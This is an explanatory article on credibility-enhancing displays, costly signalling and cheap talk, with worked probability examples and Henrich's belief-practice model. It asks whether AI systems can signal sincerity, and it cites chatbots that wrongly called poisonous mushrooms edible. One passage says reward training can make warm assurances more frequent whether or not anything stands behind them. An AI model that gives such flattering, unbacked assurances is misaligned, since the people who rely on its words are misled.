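# Credibility-enhancing displays and whether AI systems can give costly signals of sincerity

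## What is a credibility-enhancing display?

A credibility-enhancing display, or CRED, is an action that would seem costly to the person taking it if he did not hold the belief he states. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich introduced the term in 2009 to explain why so many religions ask their followers to fast and give things up, and why their beliefs spread anyway. The idea is now relevant to artificial intelligence because AI systems state beliefs and make promises to millions of people and have nothing obvious to lose if they are insincere.

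Henrich illustrates the idea with a non-religious example. Blue mushrooms and grey mushrooms grow in the same wood, and a man tells his neighbours that the blue ones are good to eat. He may believe this, or he may think the blue ones are poisonous and hope his neighbours will leave him the grey ones. He would use the same words either way, so his neighbours can't tell from them whether he is sincere. Then he picks a blue mushroom and eats it in front of them. He loses nothing by this and gets a meal if he thinks blue mushrooms are safe, but he would be very unlikely to do it if he thought they were poisonous.

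The cost in the definition is therefore one that a hypothetical liar would bear by eating a mushroom he feared. It depends on what the actor believes, so a man who wrongly thought a harmless mushroom was deadly would refuse it too. In an earlier working paper, *The evolution of costly displays, cooperation, and religion*, Henrich called such acts "inferentially potent displays". That name is clumsier but better in one respect, because it emphasizes what an onlooker can infer and avoids the word "cost", which has misled many readers.

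### Why learners need a check

People take most of what they know on trust, and they are often right to. Atran and Henrich (2010), in *The Evolution of Religion*, describe foragers who process certain plants to remove toxins without knowing what the processing does. The unprocessed plants taste fine and do little harm for months or even years, so a learner who relied on his own experience would skip the tedious work and might eventually die from the toxins. Children who watch someone perform a task with many steps copy all of them, including those that visibly do nothing, which chimpanzees leave out. Atran and Henrich take this as a sign that natural selection favoured a willingness to follow tradition over one's own judgement.

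Language makes a creature that learns this way easy to exploit. Before language, learners inferred what others believed from what they did, so anyone who wanted to persuade others to eat blue mushrooms had to eat some. Speech let people spread a belief without acting on it. Atran and Henrich suggest that humans evolved, in response, a habit of comparing what speakers say with what they do. In their example, a man condemns prostitution but secretly visits prostitutes, and a learner who finds out should give him less weight on that subject. Later writers call behaviour like his a credibility-undermining display (CRUD), an action that shows that someone does not live by the belief he states.

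The evolutionary part of this account is a conjecture. People do weigh deeds against words, but they could have learned to do so as children, after being lied to a few times, rather than inheriting the habit through natural selection. There is direct evidence for the habit itself, some of it close to the mushroom case. Atran and Henrich cite a 1975 experiment in which young children were generally unwilling to try a new food that a stranger offered as "something to eat" until they had seen the stranger eat it. They also cite research in which preaching charity to children had no effect unless the children could watch someone give. The food experiment is a little ambiguous as support for the theory, because a child who watches a stranger eat something learns both that the stranger thinks it is edible and that it is not immediately fatal, and either would be enough reason to try it.

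The literature on cultural learning calls a person whom a learner may copy a "model". Because AI systems are also called models, "demonstrator" is a clearer term for a person or AI system that a learner may copy.

Learners also favour demonstrators who are visibly skilled or successful, those who have prestige (the respect that others already pay to someone), and beliefs that most people around them hold. Learners can't tell from these cues whether a demonstrator believes what he teaches. A famous forager may know a great deal about mushrooms but mislead others about the grey ones because he wants them for himself. Atran and Henrich therefore expect learners to adopt a belief most readily when a prestigious demonstrator also backs it with a display. When a whole congregation performs the display, the number of people taking part makes learners more likely still to adopt the belief. Henrich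 also built a mathematical model in which this way of learning allows a costly practice and the belief that justifies it to sustain each other in a population.

### When a display costs nothing, and when it shows little

Henrich attached two qualifications to the idea, and both matter later for machines and companies.

A display need not be unpleasant for a sincere believer. Someone who believes that blue mushrooms are safe can enjoy eating them. Atran and Henrich make the same point about religion, arguing that people who are deeply committed to a god believe in the rewards it offers, so their sacrifices need not feel like sacrifices to them. An onlooker therefore cannot judge how strongly people believe by how much they suffer, since someone who fasts cheerfully may believe more strongly than someone who fasts miserably.

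An act done under threat or pressure is also weaker evidence of belief. If someone holds a knife to the man's throat, he will eat the blue mushroom whether he trusts it or not. Social pressure can have a similar effect. Suppose the village serves blue mushrooms at its yearly feast and shuns anyone who doesn't eat them. A doubter might eat a small one to keep his friends, so his eating is weaker evidence that the mushroom is safe. A large enough payment presumably has a similar effect. In each case, the onlooker has to ask how much more likely a believer is to do the act than a non-believer in the same position. Probability theory makes this comparison exact.

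### Talk, signals, sincerity and truth

Economists call a statement *cheap talk* when it costs the speaker the same whether or not he is sincere and nobody can verify it. The man's praise of blue mushrooms is cheap talk until he eats one. Cheap talk can still be informative when the speaker has no reason to mislead. If the man and his neighbours were going to share one pot, they could take his word. Cheap talk fails as evidence when the speaker might gain by deceiving.

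A *costly signal* is an act that is informative because it is worthwhile, on balance, for an honest sender but not for a dishonest one. The idea has roots in economics and biology. Chisausky, Bergstrom and colleagues, in *Honest signalling made simple*, note that biologists often explain honest communication among animals with the handicap hypothesis, which holds that a signal's cost deters cheats, and that the usual models of it have drawn several kinds of criticism. An onlooker learns from the difference between the honest and dishonest senders' positions, so even a large cost is uninformative if it falls equally on both for the same reward. *Undermining Mental Proof* (2024) applies this to behaviour that used to require thought. A carefully written letter is one example. If AI lets careless people write such a letter with as little effort as careful people, the letter no longer distinguishes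 them, but if AI only halves the effort for everyone, a gap remains and the letter is still some evidence of care.

A credibility-enhancing display looks much like a costly signal, and one act can be both. Signalling theory is mostly about whether the onlooker should deal with the sender, as an employer or an ally would, while Henrich's theory is about whether the onlooker comes to share the belief. Singh and Henrich (2020) distinguish these two interpretations in *Why do religious leaders observe costly prohibitions?*, a study of taboos among shamans in Mentawai, Indonesia. A shaman's self-denial might show that he is committed to cooperating with his group, or it might show how sincerely or deeply he believes.

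A statement is *sincere* if it matches what the speaker believes or intends, and *true* if it matches how things are. Suppose a man sincerely says that a blue mushroom is safe, then eats it and dies that night. Eating it was excellent evidence that he believed what he said, but poor evidence that the mushroom was safe. Neighbours who wait until morning learn something about the mushroom too. A liar with bad information may also tell the truth by accident. The distinction is even sharper for promises. When someone promises to repay a loan next year, there is no fact yet to check, so the lender has to judge both whether the borrower means it and whether he will be able to pay.

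### A speaker that eats no mushrooms

A *language model* is a computer program that writes by calculating how likely each possible next word is, given the text so far, then choosing one and repeating the process. Its behaviour depends on a vast set of adjustable numbers. Training first sets these numbers by having the program predict words in an enormous body of text. *Training by reward* (reinforcement learning) usually follows. The program produces answers, people or other programs score them, and the numbers are adjusted to make highly scored kinds of answer more likely. A chatbot is a language model that people use through conversation. An *AI agent* is a language model with tools that let it run programs, send messages or spend money over many steps. The *developer* is the company that trains the system and usually sells access to it.

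If an AI system is trained by reward and the people who score its answers like warm assurances, training will make such assurances more frequent, whether or not anything in the system corresponds to them.

An AI system can count as a demonstrator because people learn from it much as they learn from each other. *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (2025) raises the prospect that people will increasingly take their beliefs from fluent AI systems, which originally learned from people. Some people already take advice from AI about which mushrooms are safe to eat. 张 and 胡 (2026), in *真相来了丨极其不靠谱！用AI技术识别蘑菇是否有毒风险很高*, a report for China's state broadcaster, describe a family of three in Guizhou province who were all poisoned in July 2026 after cooking wild mushrooms that an AI tool had classed as non-toxic. Yang (2026), in *Why AI might be behind a surge in cases of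 mushroom poisoning*, reports that poisoning specialists in France suspect but have not confirmed that AI identification is behind a jump in cases there.

An older case comes closer to Henrich's scene, because the bot had joined a group of real foragers. 404 Media's *AI Chatbot Added to Mushroom Foraging Facebook Group* reports that a member asked the bot, FungiFriend, how to cook *Sarcosphaera coronaria*, a mushroom that people thought was edible until it killed several of them. According to Futurism's *Tragic Mushroom*, the bot described it as "edible but rare" and mentioned sautéing it in butter. Public Citizen, an American consumer group, points out that experienced foragers learn by finding, smelling, touching and sometimes tasting what grows near them. If a human member had recommended the dish, others could have asked whether he had ever eaten it, but that question makes no sense for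 a bot.

None of these AI systems gave a wrong answer in order to get the grey mushrooms for itself. The answers were mistaken, and a sincere adviser can make the same mistake. But an AI's inability to eat the mushroom also matters for accuracy. 张 and 胡 quote an expert who explains that a deadly amanita has a ring on its stem and a cup at its foot, while a similar-looking edible white species has no ring and a long root-like base, and that photographs often miss such details. Someone who plans to eat the mushroom himself has a strong reason to dig up the foot and check. His willingness to eat it is evidence that he believes what he says and, indirectly, that he took some trouble before believing it. A chatbot's answer provides neither kind of evidence. 董 (2026), in *AI辨菇，当心一键中毒*, a commentary in the *Zhejiang Daily*, describes a similar problem with money. A Mr Li in Shijiazhuang asked an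 AI what it would cost to cancel a flight. It told him to go ahead because the fee would be under 100 yuan, but the airline kept 600 and Li bore the whole loss.

People can check a chatbot's recommendations against facts. But chatbots also make promises ("I will keep this confidential") and profess values ("I care about being honest with you"). For these, the listener needs evidence of sincerity, if sincerity applies to a machine at all, and more words will not supply it. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025) takes up an earlier list of qualities that make a signal look costly to an observer (it is hard to fake, verifiable and self-sacrificing) and argues that generative AI may weaken all of them in written messages. People could already state beliefs they didn't hold with little effort, and language models let them do so at length and with every appearance of care. Researchers have used robot preachers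 to test whether people hold a machine's lack of sacrifice against it.

Whether AI can give a credibility-enhancing display is two questions, one about the system and one about its developer. The system would have to be able to do something that it would avoid if its statement were insincere. That seems to require that something can go badly for it, and that it has beliefs or intentions that its words can match or fail to match. The developer is a company with money, a reputation and staff that it can put at risk, and nobody doubts that it can lose them.

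董 recounts that in June 2026, after reports that the chatbot Doubao had misidentified a mushroom and a user had fallen ill, a vice-president of Douyin Group, the company behind it, reminded users that AI answers on matters of personal safety are for reference only. According to the machine-written summary in the OECD's *AI Misidentification of Mushroom Leads to User Poisoning in China* (2026), the chatbot itself gave explicit warnings, which the user disregarded before suffering acute kidney failure. In both accounts, the company declined to vouch for the identification. That may have been honest, but it was the opposite of a credibility-enhancing display, such as eating the mushroom to show that it is safe.

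Gulati and Oliver (2026), in *Why do we Trust Chatbots?*, propose thinking of a chatbot as a highly skilled salesperson whose objectives the deploying organisation sets. On this view, a sensible customer judges the firm rather than the salesperson. Firms have intentions of a sort, but *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) concedes that nobody can detect a developer's intentions directly. It recommends looking for signals that a developer could hardly send unless the relevant facts were true. Where faking is possible, it recommends relying on costly signals, as long as the costs are not too heavy for honest developers.

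An engineer who ate wild mushrooms because her company's app identified them as edible would be giving a credibility-enhancing display in Henrich's full sense, provided that her boss had not ordered her to eat them. Her neighbours could infer that she trusts the app to distinguish edible mushrooms from poisonous ones, but they would learn nothing about whether the app is sincere when it promises to keep a secret.

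## When does an action show what someone believes?

An action is evidence of a belief if people who hold the belief are more likely to take the action than people who don't. The strength of this evidence is measured by the *diagnostic ratio*, which statisticians call a likelihood ratio. It is the probability of the action if the actor is sincere, divided by its probability if the actor is not.

Suppose the neighbours of the man who praises blue mushrooms think there is a 0.5 probability that he believes they are safe. If he does believe it, the probability that he eats one when he gets the chance might be 0.8, because he might not be hungry. If he thinks they are poisonous, the probability might be 0.05, because he might be reckless. The diagnostic ratio is 0.8 divided by 0.05, which is 16.

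To see what the neighbours should conclude, imagine 200 such men, of whom 100 believe that blue mushrooms are safe. Eighty of the believers eat one, and so do five of the others. Of the 85 men who eat, 80 are believers, so the probability that a man who eats is sincere is about 0.94. The general rule is Bayes' theorem:

odds after seeing the action = odds before × diagnostic ratio

Odds of 1 to 1 become 16 to 1, which is the same probability of 0.94. Neighbours who started out more suspicious will end up less sure. If they had put the probability of sincerity at only 0.1, the same meal would raise it to 0.64.

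Now suppose that someone threatens the man, so that he would eat with probability 0.6 even if he thought the mushroom was poisonous. The ratio falls to 1.33, and the probability that he is sincere is only about 0.57, so his neighbours learn very little from seeing him eat. The threat would probably make believers more likely to eat as well, but even if every believer ate, the probability that he is sincere would only reach 0.63.

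The neighbours have to estimate these probabilities, and a liar can exploit that. If he has secretly taken an antidote, they will use 0.05 when the right figure is much higher, so they will trust him far too much.

### From sincerity to truth

The neighbours want to know whether blue mushrooms are safe, and the man could be sincere but wrong. Suppose that people like him are right about mushrooms 70% of the time, and that before he ate one, the neighbours thought blue mushrooms were equally likely to be safe or poisonous. If the mushrooms are safe, he may think they are safe and be right (0.94 × 0.7, or about 0.66), or he may think they are poisonous and be wrong (0.06 × 0.3, or about 0.02). The probability that they are safe is therefore about 0.68.

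| What the man does | Diagnostic ratio | Probability that he thinks blue mushrooms are safe | Probability that they are safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praises them, as he would either way | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Eats one freely | 16 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| Eats one under threat | 1.33 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Declines to eat one, with no threat | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.37 |

Declining to eat the mushrooms is also informative, which is why a credibility-undermining display can do so much damage. But even if the neighbours were certain that the man was sincere, the probability that the mushrooms are safe would only rise to 0.70. They would do better to find someone who knows more about mushrooms. If an expert who is right 95% of the time ate one under the same conditions, the probability would be about 0.90.

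A martyr who could save his life by renouncing his faith, and refuses, gives extremely strong evidence that he believes it. But people have died for doctrines that contradict each other, so some of them must have died for false ones. A martyr's death is evidence for his doctrine only to the extent that people like him tend to be right about such things, and for many religious questions nobody has a track record to check. His death is stronger evidence if he died for something he claimed to have seen himself, since people are usually more reliable about what they saw than about the nature of a god.

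For a promise, the 70% becomes the rate at which people keep such promises when they make them sincerely.

### What talk can achieve without a cost

So far we have assumed the probabilities. Economists try to derive them from what the speaker stands to gain, and they find that cheap talk can be more informative than its name suggests.

Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, imagine that a company called Rayco wants to hire Sally for one of two jobs. One is demanding and suits someone of high ability, while the other suits someone of low ability. Only Sally knows her ability. If she would be bored in a job that was too easy and miserable in one that was too hard, she can tell Rayco how able she is and has no reason to lie, because the wrong job would hurt her too.

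Now suppose that the demanding job pays better and that Rayco can't easily monitor Sally's work. She wants the job whatever her ability, so she will say she is able even if she isn't, and her claim has a diagnostic ratio of 1. *Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) gives the general result that cheap talk cannot change what the listener does if every kind of speaker wants the same response. The man who wants the grey mushrooms for himself is in this position, because he gains if his neighbours eat the blue ones whether or not he thinks the blue ones are safe.

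Most conversations fall between these extremes. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that a speaker whose interests partly match the listener's can credibly communicate roughly what they know, but not exactly. Suppose Sally's ability is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and she would like Rayco to think it is 0.1 higher than it is. She can't credibly report the exact number, because if Rayco took her at her word she would add 0.1, and if he subtracted 0.1 to correct for this she would add 0.2.

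But suppose that Rayco only listens for "low" and "high". Sally says "low" if her ability is below 0.3 and "high" if it is above, so Rayco takes "low" to mean 0.15 on average and "high" to mean 0.65. If her ability is 0.2, she would like Rayco to think it is 0.3. Saying "high" would exaggerate her ability far more than she wants and land her in a job she couldn't handle. Saying "low" gets her closer to 0.3, so she tells the truth.

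In this example, Sally can credibly use at most two words. If she wanted to exaggerate less, she and Rayco could use more words, and if she wanted to exaggerate by 0.25 or more, nothing she said would be informative. Sobel and Crawford conclude more generally that talk can be more informative when the two sides' preferences are more similar.

These results assume that people lie whenever lying benefits them. Farrell and Rabin note that real people don't seem to lie that much. They cite an experiment in which bargainers who could talk to each other did better than the theoretical maximum for purely self-interested people, which they take as a sign that some people tell the truth even when they have a reason to lie. A listener who knows that some speakers do this can reasonably give cheap talk a ratio somewhat above 1.

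### The separating condition

A speaker whose words don't convince can try doing something that a liar would not find worthwhile. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) worked out when this succeeds, using education as his example.

He supposes that an able worker is worth 2 to an employer and a less able one is worth 1, but the employer can't tell them apart. An amount of education *y* costs a less able worker *y* and an able worker *y*/2, counting effort as well as money. In this example, education teaches nothing useful. The employer decides to pay 2 to anyone with at least *y\** of education and 1 to everyone else.

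Getting the education therefore raises a worker's wage by 1. It costs a less able worker *y\**, so he will skip it if *y\** is more than 1. It costs an able worker *y\**/2, so he will get it if *y\** is less than 2. Only able workers will get it, as the employer's rule assumes, if *y\** is between 1 and 2. If *y\** is 1.5, for example, the education costs able workers 0.75 and less able workers 1.5. Economists call this a *separating equilibrium*, because the two kinds of worker do different things and nobody has a reason to change.

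The same condition applies to a display of sincerity:

cost to the sincere < value of being believed < cost to the insincere

If this *separating condition* holds, only sincere people benefit on balance from giving the display. If everyone also calculated perfectly, no insincere person would give it and its diagnostic ratio would be infinite. But people miscalculate and have unusual motives, so the probability that an insincere person gives the display is more realistically a figure like 0.05 than zero.

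How well a display shows belief depends partly on what an impostor would gain by being believed. A display can therefore work for years and then fail because being believed has become more valuable. Suppose that faking an act of devotion costs an impostor the equivalent of $1,000. The act is good evidence of devotion if all he can gain is a few free meals, but poor evidence if he can gain control of the community's savings.

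A costly practice can also be uninformative from the start. In another of Spence's equilibria, called a *pooling equilibrium*, employers expect a modest amount of education from everyone, and all workers get it because they would be paid less without it. Everyone bears the cost, and employers learn nothing about who is able. When education does separate the workers, requiring more of it than necessary has no benefit. Raising *y\** from 1.1 to 1.9 sorts them no better and costs the able ones more. If half of the workers are able, all workers would be better off if nobody could signal and employers paid everyone the average wage of 1.5.

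### Why an honest person may pay nothing

The separating condition requires the display to carry a heavy penalty for the insincere, but the sincere need not lose anything. For example, a prison gang member who means to stay loyal loses almost nothing by getting the gang's tattoo, but someone who later tried to join a rival gang might be killed for it. If only loyal members get the tattoo, it is a reliable sign of loyalty even though none of them suffers that penalty. They do run a small risk, since the gang might collapse and leave them looking for a new one.

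Sobel gives the similar example of a framed degree on a doctor's wall. A qualified doctor loses almost nothing by displaying it, while an impostor would face heavy penalties. Likewise, a warranty is cheap to offer on a sound product but expensive on a bad one.

A signal can be informative even if it is equally costly for everyone, provided that the benefits differ. Suppose a religious society puts all its recruits through the same unpleasant initiation. A recruit who wants to stay for life may find it worthwhile, but one who plans to exploit the members for a month and leave may not.

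An *index* is reliable for a different reason. A stag's roar shows other deer how big he is, because a small stag is physically unable to roar as loudly. A small stag with a great deal to gain still couldn't do it, whereas a liar with enough to gain will pay for a costly signal. (Spence uses "index" in another sense, for characteristics that a job applicant can't change, such as age.)

Some demonstrations by people come close to being indices. Sobel points out that a pianist can prove she is at least as good as her performance, because nobody can play better than they are able to. But she can't prove she is no better, since she might be playing badly on purpose. Where claims can be proved and lies are impossible, people may also reveal more than they would like. The best pianists play because it benefits them, so listeners infer that those who refuse are less good. The best of the remaining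 pianists then have a reason to play, and the process repeats.

Eating a mushroom is probably the best evidence that a man thinks it is safe. But a man who thinks it is deadly can still swallow it, so his neighbours have to consider why he ate it.

### How signalling differs from credibility-enhancing displays

Henrich's theory and signalling theory explain different things, though some researchers have described his theory as an extension of signalling theory. For example, members of a church congregation put money in the collection plate where others can see them, and the puzzle is why the practice persists when it leaves them poorer.

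On one signalling account, the gift shows that the giver is committed to the community. Other members treat generous givers better, as friends or business partners, and this is worth more to people who intend to stay. The theory assumes that some people are committed and others are not, and explains why only the committed give and why members take note of who gives. Nobody has to believe in God for this to work, or even understand what the gift communicates. Biologists apply the same theory to peacocks' tails, and a peahen presumably has no beliefs about the peacock's fitness.

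On Henrich's account, someone watching the collection infers that the givers really believe God rewards generosity, and so becomes more likely to believe it himself. Once he does, giving seems less costly to him, and he starts to give too. Henrich assumes that people learn more readily from those who act on their beliefs, and uses this to explain how the belief and the practice spread. The content of the belief matters because it has to justify the practice. The giver doesn't have to get anything in return, so the theory can explain practices that leave the people who follow them worse off.

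Neither theory can replace the other. Signalling theory alone doesn't explain how anyone comes to believe in God. A businessman who decides that generous churchgoers are safe to lend to has responded to a signal, but he may remain an atheist. Henrich's theory needs an extra assumption, such as that belief in a watchful god makes people more honest, to explain why generous givers should be better at repaying loans.

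Henrich argued that signalling theory fits religion badly because it requires a sacrifice to be a greater loss for non-believers, whereas an atheist and a believer who each give up a goat both lose one goat. This objection counts against the simplest version of the theory, in which everyone gets the same reward and only the size of the loss can separate believers from non-believers. But it is weaker than it looks, because the initiation and tattoo examples show that signalling can also work when the benefits differ, or when only a liar would ever suffer the loss.

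It is difficult to find evidence that favours one theory over the other, because both fit the finding that people trust those who make sacrifices. To confirm the signalling account, researchers would also have to show that people who make sacrifices are more cooperative and that faking would not be worthwhile. The last part is the hardest to show, because hardly anyone fakes a signal that is working. Biologists can attach long feathers to short-tailed male birds and see what happens, but nobody has found a good equivalent for religious devotion. Henrich's theory makes a more specific psychological prediction, that a display works by changing *second-order beliefs* (what an observer thinks the demonstrator believes), which experimenters can measure directly.

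### A signal that lost its cost

Job applications are an unusually clear case of a signal that language models have made easier to produce. Employers used to learn something from an application that addressed the details of the job, because writing one took time and thought. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied what happened to this signal on Freelancer.com, where employers post short jobs and workers apply with a price and a written proposal. The proposals mattered because employers had little else to judge applicants by. Galdin said in the Tuck School of Business article *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?* that employers receive around 60 applications within a few minutes.

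The study covers about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024, with 2.7 million applications from 212,000 workers. Galdin and Silbert compared the periods before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. They used a language model to score how well each proposal was tailored to the job, on questions such as whether the worker had clearly read the description. Proposals nearly identical to another by the same worker got a score of zero. They estimated effort from the time between a worker first clicking on the job and submitting the proposal.

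Before ChatGPT, employers valued tailored proposals highly. A proposal that scored one standard deviation higher on tailoring improved a worker's chance of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26, when the average price was about $149. Employers had good reason to value tailoring, because better-tailored proposals tended to come from workers who had put in more effort, and those workers were more likely to complete the job. The average worker spent only about a minute and a half reading the job description and writing the proposal, but that was apparently enough to help employers tell workers apart.

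After ChatGPT was released, employers' willingness to pay for tailoring fell sharply, and tailoring no longer predicted whether a hired worker would complete the job. Among proposals written with the website's own AI tool, those with higher scores tended to have taken less effort. In terms of the diagnostic ratio, workers who would fail had become almost as likely to send a well-tailored proposal as workers who would succeed.

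Over the same period, the average number of applications per job also rose from 29 to 63, and AI may have changed which jobs employers posted and how well workers did them. To isolate the effect of losing the signal, Galdin and Silbert built a mathematical model in the style of Spence, fitted it to data from before ChatGPT, and simulated a market in which proposals revealed nothing about ability. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often, and average wages fell by 5%.

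These hiring figures describe a hypothetical market in which the signal has disappeared completely, so they do not measure AI's effect on real hiring. The simulated loss was large partly because workers' visible characteristics, including their reputation on the website, explained only about 3% of the variation in ability. An employer with good references or a practical test would lose less.

Other studies also found that AI helps weaker writers most, but their findings differ on what applicants gain from it. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) also used Freelancer.com data and found that workers with access to the AI tool wrote better-tailored letters and heard back from employers more often. *Labor market signals* (2026) found that AI improved letters but did not lead to more interviews, because the improvements were mostly in standard passages that recruiters pay less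 attention to.

*Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, an Empiricrafting podcast episode with the economist Bo Cowgill, discusses his argument that AI can make applicants easier to tell apart under some conditions. If skilled people benefit much more from AI than unskilled people do, the gap between their letters will widen. But evidence from Freelancer.com suggests the gap has narrowed, at least for short proposals that a machine can write from the job description alone.

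Recruiters may respond by looking for signs that a person did the work. In *Labor market signals*, recruiters who learned that applicants were using AI placed more value on high-quality letters written without it. But this also gives applicants more reason to pass off an AI-written letter as their own, and if that is very easy to do, the separating condition fails again.

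## How can a costly practice and a belief sustain each other?

While employers on Freelancer.com only had to decide whom to hire, churchgoers who watch a collection may take up both the belief and the giving. If they do, their own giving helps to persuade others. Henrich used his mathematical model to test whether this loop could sustain a practice even if it leaves its followers worse off.

In one of his examples, some people believe that eating a lot of vegetable protein will make them healthier and more attractive. This gives them a reason to eat large amounts of tofu, which he describes as expensive and bland. Others don't hold this belief, though some of them are willing to sell tofu. The model tracks the share of the population who hold the belief (φ, or phi) and the share who eat the tofu (*q*).

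### How the learners decide

At each step, every learner meets one demonstrator. If they differ in belief or practice, the learner may adopt the demonstrator's version, and is more likely to do so the better the demonstrator compares with him.

A learner deciding whether to eat tofu compares how well eaters and non-eaters are doing. A non-eater scores 1, and an eater scores 1 − *c*, where *c* is the cost of the practice. A learner who already believes in tofu adds *b* to the eater's score, because the belief makes eating it attractive. A share φ of learners hold this belief, so the average advantage of eating tofu is *b*φ − *c*.

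When a learner decides what to believe, success matters again, but he also discounts whatever the demonstrator says by σ (sigma), because people can easily say things they don't believe. If the demonstrator praises tofu and eats it, the learner reduces this discount by ψ (psi). If the demonstrator dismisses tofu and doesn't eat it, the learner reduces the discount by δ (delta), which is normally smaller than ψ because a person might believe in tofu but not buy it because of the price.

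| Symbol | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| *c* | Cost of the practice | 0.2 |
| *b* | Attraction that the belief adds to the practice | 0.4 |
| ψ | Credibility that a believer gains by doing the practice | 0.1 |
| δ | Credibility that a non-believer gains by not doing it | 0.05 |
| σ | General distrust of talk | Makes no difference |
| β | Speed of learning | 0.2 |

These rules give the change in each share over one step:

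Δ*q* = β*q*(1 − *q*)(*b*φ − *c*)

Δφ = ½βφ(1 − φ)[ψ*q* − δ(1 − *q*) − *c*ψ*q*]

The terms *q*(1 − *q*) and φ(1 − φ) are zero when everyone is alike, because learners then have no one different to learn from. The square bracket compares the credibility of believers with that of non-believers. Believers gain ψ*q* from those among them who eat tofu, but lose *c*ψ*q* because tofu eaters look less successful. Non-believers gain δ(1 − *q*) from those among them who abstain.

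The general distrust σ cancels out because learners discount praise and dismissal of tofu equally. A very suspicious population and a fairly trusting one will therefore move in the same direction if ψ and δ are the same in both.

### Two tipping points

The practice spreads if *b*φ is greater than *c*, which means that the share of believers must exceed

φ = *c*/*b*

The belief spreads if (1 − *c*)ψ*q* is greater than δ(1 − *q*). Collecting the terms in *q* and dividing by δ shows that the share of people who practise must exceed

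*q* = 1/[(ψ/δ)(1 − *c*) + 1]

With the values in the table, the first threshold is 0.2/0.4, or 0.5. The second is 1/(2 × 0.8 + 1), or about 0.385.

Take a town of 100,000 in which 60,000 people believe in tofu and 50,000 eat it. Both shares are above their thresholds, and after one step:

Δ*q* = 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × (0.24 − 0.2) = 0.002

Δφ = 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.4 × (0.05 − 0.025 − 0.01) = 0.00036

The town has gained 200 tofu eaters and 36 believers. These gains are small, but each makes the next slightly easier, because more believers make eating tofu more attractive and more eaters make the belief more credible. This continues until the whole town holds the belief and eats tofu.

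Now suppose that only 40,000 believe and 30,000 eat:

Δ*q* = 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.7 × (0.16 − 0.2) = −0.00168

Δφ = 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.6 × (0.03 − 0.035 − 0.006) = −0.000264

The town loses 168 eaters and about 26 believers, and it continues in this direction until nobody believes and nobody eats.

If one share is above its threshold and the other is below, the result depends on which changes faster, which with these values is usually the practice. If 60% believe and 30% eat, the share who eat passes 38.5% before belief has declined much, and the whole town ends up converted. If 40% believe and 50% eat, the eaters give up long before persuading enough of their neighbours, and both belief and practice die out.

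The town therefore has two stable states, one with the costly practice and one without it, and each recovers from small disturbances. A few sceptics in a town of believers will mostly come to believe. A few believers in a town of sceptics will fail to convert it, even if they eat tofu faithfully, because almost everyone who watches them sees only an expense and is surrounded by other sceptics who act on their disbelief.

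Something has to start the costly state. In a small group, chance could be enough, since a band of ten needs only six believers and four people who practise. A ruler could also impose the practice, but eating tofu under orders is weaker evidence of belief, so ψ would be lower. Henrich expects successful religions to begin with prestigious people who make sacrifices, because learners attend to them more than the model's single random meeting allows.

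The costly state is also possible only if *b* is greater than *c*. Few diets would meet this condition if the cost were pain or mutilation, but some religious beliefs could. Henrich gives the example of an eternal, blissful afterlife that people can reach only by performing a rite. The cost of the rite is trivial by comparison, but only to someone who believes in the afterlife.

He also concludes that if displays add no credibility (ψ and δ are both zero), only the state without the practice is stable. Strictly speaking, though, his equations then keep the share of believers constant, whatever its value. A costly practice could continue among them, but if an accident reduced their numbers, nothing would restore them.

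### Why truth makes no difference

Henrich deliberately gives neither belief an advantage of its own. In his model, people who believe in tofu are no more successful than people who don't, and the idea is no easier to remember than its opposite. The equations also have no term for whether tofu is good for anyone. A real and visible health benefit would lower *c*, which could help a true belief spread. But nobody can see whether the dead have reached an afterlife, and a false belief about it would spread exactly as a true one would, given the same parameter values.

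In the costly state, everyone is sincere, so a visitor who watched the whole town eat tofu would be right to infer that 100,000 people believed in it. But they learned the belief from each other, so their numbers add almost nothing to whatever evidence the first believers had. If the founder was guessing, the whole town sincerely believes a guess. A careful learner would ask how each demonstrator came to his belief, but the learners in the model simply add ψ whenever they see someone act on a belief he professes.

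The equations don't explain why practices should be costly either. Raising *c* while holding ψ fixed raises both thresholds, so a free practice that was just as convincing would spread more easily. Cost can help only if costlier displays are more convincing. Suppose a harsher practice raised *c* from 0.2 to 0.3 but doubled ψ to 0.2. The threshold for the belief would fall from 38.5% of people practising to 26%, but the threshold for the practice would rise from 50% of people believing to 75%.

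Henrich lists several simplifications in his model that he leaves for later work to address. People either hold the belief or don't, and either perform the practice or don't, so the model leaves out doubt and partial observance. A display also has one fixed strength. He multiplies a demonstrator's success by the demonstrator's credibility, but he could have added or subtracted a term instead. He also treats the practice as a habit that people copy. Some of the most striking displays are instead single decisions made in rare circumstances, such as when a believer chooses to die rather than obey a persecutor's order to renounce his god, and most people who would make that choice never face it.

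The equations also treat belief and practice as independent, so that a believer is no more likely than anyone else to eat tofu. This simplification may matter more. It is reasonable if people often pick up one without the other. If the two always went together, believers would all be visibly poorer than non-believers, which would make learners less likely to adopt the belief. With the values in the table, this disadvantage would outweigh the credibility the practice adds.

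### From one population to many groups

People in real towns rarely all agree. A computer simulation published in 2011 extended the model to 300 simulated people and started with 20 groups that had costly practices. People joined or left a group depending on whom they met, rather than copying a belief and a practice separately. Groups dissolved if they became too small and split if they grew beyond 30 members. The researchers ran the simulation 100 times, for 5,000 rounds each time.

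In the version closest to Henrich's assumptions, average membership was between about 120 and 230 of the 300 simulated people, depending on how easy the researchers made it to join and leave. So costly groups could persist alongside people who belonged to none, which the original equations don't allow. Membership was 48% higher on average when people could also meet enemies and each meeting pushed them towards joining a group.

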